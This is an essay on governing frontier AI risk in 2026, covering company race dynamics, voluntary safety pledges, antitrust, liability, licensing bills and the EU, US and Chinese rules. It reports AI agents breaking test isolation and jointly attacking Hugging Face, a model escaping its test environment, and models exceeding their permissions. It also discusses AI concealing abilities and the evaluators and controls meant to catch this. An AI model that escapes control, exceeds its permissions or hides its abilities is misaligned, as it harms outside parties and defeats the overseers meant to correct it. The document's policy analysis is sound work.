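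Greater fear of disaster helps only if the companies trust each other. If the risk is above 30%, hurrying against a cautious rival is worth less than 70 points, so two cautious companies would stay cautious. But if A expects B to hurry anyway, A's caution no longer prevents the disaster and only gives B the prize. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI has complained of a similar uncertainty, saying it paused training, to its competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

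Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, they also found that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. A team that cannot see its rivals' progress may hope that it is far ahead, but a team that knows its rivals are level with it has a strong reason to cut corners. This complicates the case for openness. Inspectors who confirmed that a rival was keeping its safety promises would make caution easier, but if they also revealed how close the rival was to finishing, they could speed up the race.

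### What happened to the promises

In 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, including on safety testing and security. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores OpenAI highest for compliance, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, each score at least 60%. These scores are respectable for unenforced promises, and they suggest that reputation has some effect on the companies with most at stake. But the commitments were often too vague to establish what would count as compliance, and the White House created no mechanism to monitor it. The scores are based on public information, so they may omit work that a company did not disclose.

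The Seoul commitments went further. The signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. They also promised to publish safety frameworks, but by late 2025 eight of the 20 signatories had not, including all three Chinese companies, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*.

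In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used 65 criteria to score the 12 frameworks that companies did publish. They found many of the commitments too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do, or to check afterwards whether it had kept them. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of about 18%. The criteria are demanding because they come partly from safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power, but most companies could have scored much higher by copying one another's practices.

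In February 2026, Anthropic removed from its framework one of the clearest promises in the industry, a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new version, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In terms of the payoff table, Anthropic had promised to stay cautious whatever its rivals did, and it withdrew the promise for the case in which caution would make it lose the race. A pledge matters most in that case, because a company with a long lead can wait without falling behind, whether or not it has promised to.

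### The incidents and pauses of 2026

The attack on Hugging Face weakened the claim that companies know best what their systems are doing. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test with about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, later found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

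When disclosure is voluntary, the company that caused an incident decides when to tell the people affected. According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. OpenAI also delayed telling the Australian government about an incident involving the online portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme.

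On the other hand, both companies gave up valuable time in response to safety concerns. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and shifted resources towards safety after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI says it restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August. The escape that led to the 11-day pause happened about three weeks later, so the first round of improvements had not been enough to prevent it.

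OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within its permissions, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This is probably the best example of a company withholding a product under its own safety rules, although outsiders cannot tell how much revenue it lost.

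By December, OpenAI's training pauses were over. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported the company's 23 October announcement that it had resumed both training and internal use of its most advanced systems. If Radar Digital's date of 1 October for the restart is right, the public learned of it three weeks after it happened.

Anthropic's delay, which Amodei announced on 30 November, was still in force. The company had postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. No particular incident prompted the decision, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Researchers from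 METR, whom Anthropic had invited to study its internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week delay means losing about as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have meant the year before.

Investors did not seem to mind the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, less than two weeks after they began trading. This is weak evidence, since investors may have been reacting to something else, but it does not support the idea that investors always punish caution.

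Another of Anthropic's measures gives a better idea of how cautious a company can be on its own. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day waiting period before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve future models, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. Amodei wants the law to make all companies wait 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long.

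### Inspectors inside the companies

Amodei had already argued in September that the industry as a whole should slow down. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) links to *Pacing the Frontier*, an earlier letter from AI company employees. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Today's models give researchers plenty to study, he argues, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over computers across the internet.

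Under the three-step plan proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, companies would accept embedded evaluators, developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same.

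An embedded evaluator works for an outside organisation such as METR but has access similar to an employee's. Evaluators check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Embedded evaluators can observe how the company uses its models internally. They could also assure rivals that the company is being cautious, which would make those rivals more likely to stay cautious themselves.

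The comparison with banks is too favorable, because a company that voluntarily invites evaluators can also dismiss them, which a bank cannot do to its supervisor. The evaluators in Amodei's September plan also have no power to stop a training run. Still, evaluators have already produced information that outsiders would not otherwise have had, including METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models are improving.

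On 29 September President Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement with similar aims. It has four layers, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes:

- The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in relation to cyber, biological and chemical threats, and prevents them from hacking other systems.
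- An internal team checks that these controls work.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator checks them again.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company fixes any problems.

The signatories were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, and Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

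The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". It specifies neither a common auditor nor a testing method, so a company could choose a lenient auditor and an easy test. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and the text says "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Trump said at the same event that the contest for superintelligence, above all with China, would have a winner and a loser and probably no second place. If companies see their own contest the same way, the loser's payoff in the table falls from 40 points to 0, and caution becomes harder to sustain.

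### Why competitors cannot simply agree to slow down

The obvious way for AI companies to stop racing each other is to agree to slow down, but American antitrust law makes this risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts almost automatically condemn competitors who agree to limit output. If OpenAI and Anthropic jointly held back their next models for six months, customers could complain that the agreement had deprived them of better products.

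A concern for safety is a poor defence against an antitrust charge. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had chosen competition as the general rule and only Congress could make exceptions.

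The law still permits companies to take some steps. Each may pause on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. They may usually share safety research and develop technical standards together, and they may jointly ask for a law that binds them all. They can also ask the Justice Department whether it would challenge a plan, but a favourable answer would not prevent private lawsuits, in which successful plaintiffs can recover three times their losses. It is uncertain how a court would treat a narrower agreement, such as one not to release any model that fails a shared safety test. Amodei describes some forms of coordination as "legally challenging" and says they need government support.

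Antitrust lawyers have good reason to be suspicious of a shared limit on how fast companies develop AI, because it would help whichever company was ahead to stay ahead. Karpf points out that Anthropic was in the lead when its chief executive called for such a limit.

A few hours after Amodei published his November essay, OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each limit. OpenAI favours measuring capability with a combination of tests that includes perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss some improvements, such as those from step-by-step reasoning. InfoCom adds that OpenAI calculated its published scores with internal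 code, so outsiders cannot verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits. Without a measure that rivals can check, such an agreement would do little to solve the problem in the payoff table.

### Lessons from chemicals and nuclear power

Other dangerous industries have tried self-regulation for long enough to show results. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. The American chemical industry's trade association later launched Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt. In its early years the programme had no outside inspectors and no explicit penalties for members who did not comply.

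*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (Andrew King and Michael Lenox, 2000) compared members of the programme with other companies, using government data on toxic emissions from several thousand American plants between 1987 and 1996, weighted by each chemical's toxicity. Members improved more slowly than non-members. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, 2013) found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to similar plants outside the programme. A likely explanation is that the worst companies could benefit from the programme's reputation without paying for improvements.

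Self-regulation had more success in American nuclear power. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the companies that ran the country's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Joseph Rees studied it in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), whose title refers to the companies' fear that one more serious accident, at any plant, could end the whole industry. The institute sends teams of experts, including staff from other companies, to inspect and grade each plant. It reveals the grades at a private meeting of the chief executives, where those with badly run plants have to face their peers. Poor grades can also make insurance more expensive.

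Unplanned automatic shutdowns, a common sign of trouble, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one in the early 1990s. The institute cannot take all the credit, because the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission became stricter in the same period. Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the institute depended on the regulator. The institute's inspectors criticised the plant for years with little effect. In 1987 the commission closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. The institute then blamed the owner's senior management, and the company's top executives soon left.

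| | Chemicals in the 1990s | Nuclear power after 1979 | AI in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Members assessed themselves | Teams from a shared institute | Evaluators whom each company invites |
| Cost of poor conduct | No explicit penalty | Peer pressure, dearer insurance, possible closure by the regulator | Mainly bad publicity, plus some new legal duties |
| Commercial rivalry | Strong | Weak, because most operators had regional monopolies | Strong |

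Self-regulation worked for nuclear power because outsiders could inspect each plant, poor performers faced consequences, and a regulator could close a plant whose operator ignored its peers. It also helped that the operators did not compete for customers, so none lost business by taking extra care or sharing lessons from accidents.

AI companies could copy the institute's inspections, grades and meetings within months. Some also seem to recognise that an accident at one company could hurt them all. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. But an AI company can win customers from a rival that stumbles or slows down, which a nuclear operator in the 1980s could not. AI companies therefore need stronger penalties than the nuclear industry did to keep them cautious. They cannot easily impose such penalties on one another, partly because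 of antitrust law, and they have no power over a company that refuses to join. According to Asianet Newsable, Amodei now says that voluntary action by individual companies will not be enough and that safety requirements must become mandatory.

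## Binding state rules: the case and the laws

A binding rule covers every developer in a country, including those that would never join a voluntary scheme. The economic case for binding rules is that an AI disaster would do more damage to the world than to the company that caused it.

### What lawsuits can and cannot do

Under liability law, a company with a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of damage has an expected liability of $10 million, so it will spend up to that much to remove the risk. Removing the risk is worth the same amount to everyone else. Officials do not need to understand the model, because the company picks the cheapest remedy.

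This reasoning fails once the damage exceeds what the company owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk of causing $100 trillion of damage, nearly a year's output of the world economy. The expected harm is $1 trillion, but the company can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. If a $50 billion safety programme would remove the risk, the world would gain 20 times the cost of the programme, while the company would lose $40 billion by paying for it.

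| Damage, at a 1% risk | Expected harm | Expected payment | Share of the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | 100% |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $10 billion | 100% |
| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $10 billion | 10% |
| $100 trillion | $1 trillion | $10 billion | 1% |
| Human extinction | Beyond price | Nothing, since nobody could sue | None |

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell concluded that lawsuits do better than safety regulation where companies know much more about the risks than officials do, and that regulation does better where companies could not pay for the harm or might never face a suit. All three conditions hold for frontier AI. The companies' knowledge matters most in ordinary accidents and their inability to pay matters most in catastrophes, so there is a good case for using both lawsuits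 and regulation.

Developers might escape liability even after a disaster that left many survivors able to sue. If a terrorist used a chatbot to help make a pathogen, the victims' families would have to show which model he used, that he would have failed without it, and that its developer should have foreseen his crime.

Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes getting around the limit on what a company can pay by having courts award extra damages after small accidents that could easily have been catastrophic. This remedy fails when a catastrophe is likely enough that the extra damages exceed what the company can pay. Suppose the company above also has a 20% chance of causing such a small accident. To make it face the full expected harm of $1 trillion, a court would have to charge it $5 trillion after the accident, five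 times what the company is worth. If the chance of the $100 trillion disaster were only 1 in 10,000, the expected harm would be $10 billion and the extra damages $50 billion, which the company could pay.

If insurance were compulsory, insurers would inspect developers and charge careless ones more, because their own money would be at stake. But no insurer has $100 trillion either. American law caps the liability of nuclear operators at roughly $16 billion per accident and relies on licensing to prevent anything worse.

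A reasonable objection to this argument is that companies also capture little of the good they do. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations, while customers got nearly all the rest. If an AI company ignores 99% of the harm and 98% of the benefit, it isn't obvious that it builds too much. But the two errors don't cancel out when the company decides how carefully to build, because six more months of testing would delay the benefits by six months, while a catastrophe could end them permanently.

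Liability is best suited to accidents that leave a solvent company and a victim who can identify it, as the attack on Hugging Face did. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes two federal bills for such cases, the AI Agent Accountability Act of Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy and the CLAIM Act of Representative Lori Trahan. Both would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking. CSIS's think-tank essay *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation* (2023) argued that legislators could leave courts to settle who is liable through discovery, trial and appeal. That would take years, but discovery forces each side to hand over internal documents, which can expose safety failures that no company would publish.

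### The case for checks before the harm

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues made an early case for regulating AI before harm occurs, for three reasons. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, and developers may miss them. It is hard to stop users from misusing a model after release. Models also spread quickly through theft, publication or imitation, so a dangerous one might be on thousands of computers by the time a court heard a case.

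"Frontier AI Regulation" (2023) proposed three building blocks: safety standards, a duty to register and report so that officials could see what developers were doing, and a way to enforce the standards. Enforcement could include requiring a licence to release a frontier model, and perhaps to train one.

Legislators have mostly started with reporting requirements. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which an expert group wrote for the state's governor in 2025, recommended transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and third-party assessment, but did not recommend licences. More people now want the state to be able to intervene. In November 2026, Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

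### How a licensing decision would work

No American or European law yet requires a licence to train a frontier model, but existing laws and bills contain most of the parts a licensing system would need.

The law must first specify what triggers the duty to apply. Most proposals use training compute, because a company can calculate it before training starts. The usual American threshold is 10²⁶ operations, which 100,000 chips would reach in about 29 days if each performed 400 trillion useful operations a second. Dangerous abilities would be a more accurate trigger, but nobody can measure them until the model exists. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, a bill in the U.S. Congress, combined compute with purpose by covering models above 10²⁶ operations that were either general-purpose or designed for work on biology, chemistry, nuclear development or cyber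 capabilities.

The company then submits its evidence. Before release, a regulator could examine the model itself. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a U.S. Senate bill, would let the Department of Energy request a model's code, training data and weights. Before training there is no model to examine, so the company could offer only its plans, tests of smaller models and forecasts of what the larger one will do. Such forecasts are unreliable, so a sensible system would require one decision before training and another before anyone, including the company's own staff, used the model.

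The reviewer can be a government agency or an independent verifier, a private body that the state authorises to audit developers. The main U.S. federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would use verifiers. To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its testing methods for approval. It would lose the licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had spotted the defect and recommended a remedy that the developer ignored. This would give verifiers a reason to be strict, but they would also have a reason to be lenient, because each developer would choose its own verifier.

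The decision needs a standard. Under the FRONTIER Act, a model's safeguards are acceptable if its anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. This is the expected-utility rule in legal language. Read literally, it would allow even a model with a 1% chance of causing extinction if the expected benefits were large enough. The alternative is to cap the risk, whatever the benefits. Aviation regulators ask airliner makers to show that a catastrophic failure of any one system will happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. AI developers have no comparable way to calculate how often their models will fail, so a strict cap might block every model.

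A company needs somewhere to appeal if the regulator refuses it a licence. The FRONTIER Act offers a partial template in its emergency orders, which would let the Secretary of Commerce stop work on a dangerous system. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to the federal courts in Washington. In a licensing appeal, by contrast, the company would have to justify its application. So if nobody can prove whether a model is dangerous, the developer would win a challenge to an emergency order and could go ahead, but would lose a licensing appeal and have to wait.

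Monitoring would continue after approval because developers keep changing their models. The licence holder would report accidents, admit inspectors and apply again after a substantial change. Under the FRONTIER Act, such changes can include adding a new feature or publishing the weights. Publishing the weights needs the strictest review because it cannot be undone.

### Laws in force and bills in Congress

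The table covers the main Western laws and bills as they stood at the start of December 2026.

| Law or bill | Applies to | Main duties | Penalty | Status | Can the state stop training or release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Strictest rules: models presumed to pose "systemic risk", above 10²⁵ operations | Test models, reduce risks, report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force; fines possible since August 2026 | Release only |
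| California, SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only for developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 | Neither |
| California, SB 813 | Auditors who want official recognition | Meet criteria for expertise and independence | Loss of recognition | Signed September 2026; criteria due by January 2028 | Neither |
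| New York, RAISE Act | Large developers, with the same revenue threshold as SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, with faster incident reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | In force from January 2027 | Neither |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with more duties for larger developers | Publish reports and frameworks, undergo audits, hire a verifier | Up to $1 million a day; $10 million a day for defying an emergency order | In House committee | Both, by emergency order |
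| Federal S. 2938 | Models above 10²⁶ operations | Take part in government tests and hand over materials | At least $1 million a day | In Senate committee | Release only, if the developer does not take part |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large developers to write, publish and obey safety frameworks, which were previously voluntary. However, the state does not set the thresholds in these frameworks, and a company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause is the kind of change this rule allows. The maximum fine is only $1 million, which a company just above the law's revenue threshold takes in about every 18 hours. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill shows that legislators cut the maximum from $10 million and removed assessments of internal use from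 public disclosure. The state's Office of Emergency Services gets confidential summaries of them instead.

Developers must report a critical safety incident to that office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But under SB 53, loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so it would probably count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury requirement, so OpenAI would have had to report the attack under that bill.

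New York's law was originally stricter, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the final version cut the maximum fines to a tenth. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules, so New York could tighten some duties without a new law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois also has a frontier safety statute, SB 315, which Trahan's office groups with the California and New York laws.

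California's second law, SB 813, provides for official recognition of independent verifiers but doesn't require anyone to hire them. To encourage developers to seek verification, an early draft would have told courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, unless the victim proved otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). This could have weakened liability in ordinary accidents, where it works best. The final text says that an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a victim's lawsuit (reproduced in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Developers therefore have less reason to pay for an audit than under the draft, although a good one may still help them in court.

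The EU's rules go further. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and the code of practice that explains how to comply lists loss of control as one of them. If the European Commission finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A company with $50 billion in revenue could face a fine of $1.5 billion. But the Commission's power covers only models on the European market, so it cannot forbid a training run in California or the internal use there of a model never offered to Europeans.

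Only the FRONTIER Act would let officials stop training and internal use directly. The Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, then a final one for up to 90. Each renewal of the final order would need a new finding of danger. The danger must be an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as present or impending. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from certain kinds of incident, so the Secretary would not have to prove a risk of extinction. The main difficulty would be finding evidence in time, especially if the system concealed its abilities. The bill would also bar other federal officials from restricting a frontier model on these grounds.

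Two details of the bill could leave dangerous developers with few duties. First, a developer would count as large, and so have to write a safety framework and undergo audits, only if it had taken in more than $50 million over three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI. A well-funded laboratory that sold nothing while it worked on superintelligence would escape these duties, although it would still face emergency orders. Second, officials could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. As training methods improve, models below the threshold may become as dangerous as those above it are today, and only Congress could extend the law to them.

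S. 2938, which Hawley introduced with Senator Richard Blumenthal, would ban developers from releasing an advanced model unless they took part in government tests. This is weaker than licensing, because a developer could still release a model that failed every test. The ban would not cover internal use. The bill's main purpose is to gather evidence for a permanent system. Within 360 days the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend one to Congress, including any licensing requirements, and the programme would also develop options such as nationalisation. The bill's definition of loss of control is broad enough to cover much ordinary faulty software, because it includes any system that behaves contrary to its instructions.

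China already requires something close to a licence for release. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company whose public service could influence opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, the company waits for their approval before launching. The tests mainly concern content. A technical standard from 2024 lists 31 risks, including the subversion of state power, discrimination and the theft of trade secrets, and requires acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of test questions. The standard also recommends caution about systems that could deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves, but it sets no test for these abilities. The measures exempt models that are not offered to the public, so they would not stop a company from building a dangerous system for its own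 use. The measures do little about existential risk, though the habit of asking permission would make stricter rules easier to introduce.

### Congress after the midterms

The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Lau and colleagues put them at 259 or more of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Any bill the old Congress has not passed will lapse when the new one meets on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and S. 2938 would then have to reintroduce those bills.

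A bill needs only a simple majority in the House. In the Senate, opponents can usually filibuster, or prolong debate indefinitely, unless 60 senators vote to end it. If all 56 Democrats voted together, they would still need four Republicans. The bill would then go to President Trump, who could veto it. Overriding the veto would take at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives. The Democrats could abolish the filibuster with their own votes, but this would gain them little on AI while Trump was willing to veto their bills.

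His position is less settled than his rhetoric suggests. In September he called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*). Two weeks later he signed the accord with the AI companies, which leaves room for later legislation. In the legislative framework it published in March, his administration opposed a new federal body to regulate AI broadly and demanded pre-emption, meaning that national law would displace state laws (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*).

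Pre-emption also caused problems for the FRONTIER Act. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Trahan, a Democrat, took the bill from a 269-page draft they had released in June. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the leaders of a House commission on AI, including the Democrat Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". As introduced in July, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and perhaps a vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

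After the election Trahan began to rewrite the bill. Lau and colleagues say her new version would require more incident reports, add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, and displace only state laws that are less strict. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The new version will appeal more to Democrats who want to protect state laws, but it gives up much of what the White House hoped to gain from a national law. Trahan can probably get it through the House without Obernolte, but without Republicans like him she has little chance of overcoming a filibuster, let alone a veto.

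Other members have more drastic plans. Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would make developers maintain a way to shut their systems down and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it, while the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced AI development. House leaders of both parties are closer to agreement on chips, and supported adding export restrictions to the annual defence bill after the scandal that led Jensen Huang to resign from Nvidia, which reinstated him 11 days later. Such restrictions would limit what Chinese developers can build but would not impose any safety duties on American ones.

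New state laws may come sooner than a federal one. The Democrats gained six governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. For now, the European Commission is the only Western authority in the table that can order a frontier model off the market, and American developers must obey it to sell in the EU.

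## The case against regulating on grounds of existential risk

Most opponents of these laws accept that AI can do harm, but they object to restricting companies now to prevent a catastrophe that may turn out to be impossible. Some think the evidence is too weak to justify coercion, some point to what people would lose if progress slowed, and some expect rules written this early to regulate the wrong thing. These are separate arguments, and the people who make them want different policies.

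### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have made the fullest case that the evidence for existential risk is too weak to justify regulating AI on that basis. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their paper, *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world, but over decades and under human control.

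"AI as Normal Technology" separates inventing a method from turning it into products and from people's adoption of those products. Invention can be fast, but the other two stages rarely are. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity figures, because factories gained little until their owners redesigned them around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes could do serious harm. A program for detecting sepsis, which relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

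On extinction, Narayanan and Kapoor think that most of the danger comes from deploying AI, and that organisations trust a system with important decisions only after it has done well on lesser ones. If someone sent a robot to fetch paperclips quickly and it stole them, its owner would switch it off long before anyone let it run a factory. A system that hid its aims until it was powerful would pass these early trials. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, which developers can tackle by examining the system's internals and using other AI to catch it.

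"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment, in which a system pursues aims its makers never intended, a "speculative" risk. This means that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. By contrast, a 10% estimate for nuclear war mostly reflects how unpredictable events are, and more observation would not reduce that much.

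Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not use estimates of AI risk in cost-benefit analysis, because neither past cases nor an exact model supports those estimates. They also argue that a liberal state cannot legitimately limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They count the belief in uncontrollable superintelligence among these.

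### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into resilience, a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. This includes finding and repairing weaknesses in hospitals, schools and power grids before attackers using AI can exploit them, and guarding against engineered diseases by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These defences also work against attackers who don't use AI.

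The alternative is nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models. It depends on a single barrier, so one theft of a model's weights or one cheaper training method could defeat it. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, which the same two researchers published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, compares AI with nuclear weapons. Inspectors can partly control those weapons because they require enriched uranium. The essay argues that AI has no equivalent bottleneck and that publicly available models are only months behind the best ones, so each restriction would soon need a harsher one to support it.

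The essay gives three signs that an intervention is extraordinary: it acts on harms that have not yet occurred, it restricts people other than those who would cause the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. An intervention with more of these signs needs a stronger justification. A licensing law passed by Congress would have the first two. In the 1990s the US government restricted the export of encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

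Resilience requires that someone survive to recover, so it suits hacking and most pandemics far better than extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that some of their favoured measures, such as encouraging open-weight models, could make a superintelligent system harder to contain. They recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course, but nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published.

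The sharpest reply, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes both the claim that advanced AI would spread slowly and the claim that governments may give a risk low priority because it is speculative. The incidents of 2026 provided some evidence for each side.

### What the incidents changed

In AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* (September 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor admitted that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies develop and test models, wrongly trusted companies to take basic precautions, and underestimated how fast hacking abilities could improve. These are large concessions. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had adopted the model, so slow adoption offered no protection.

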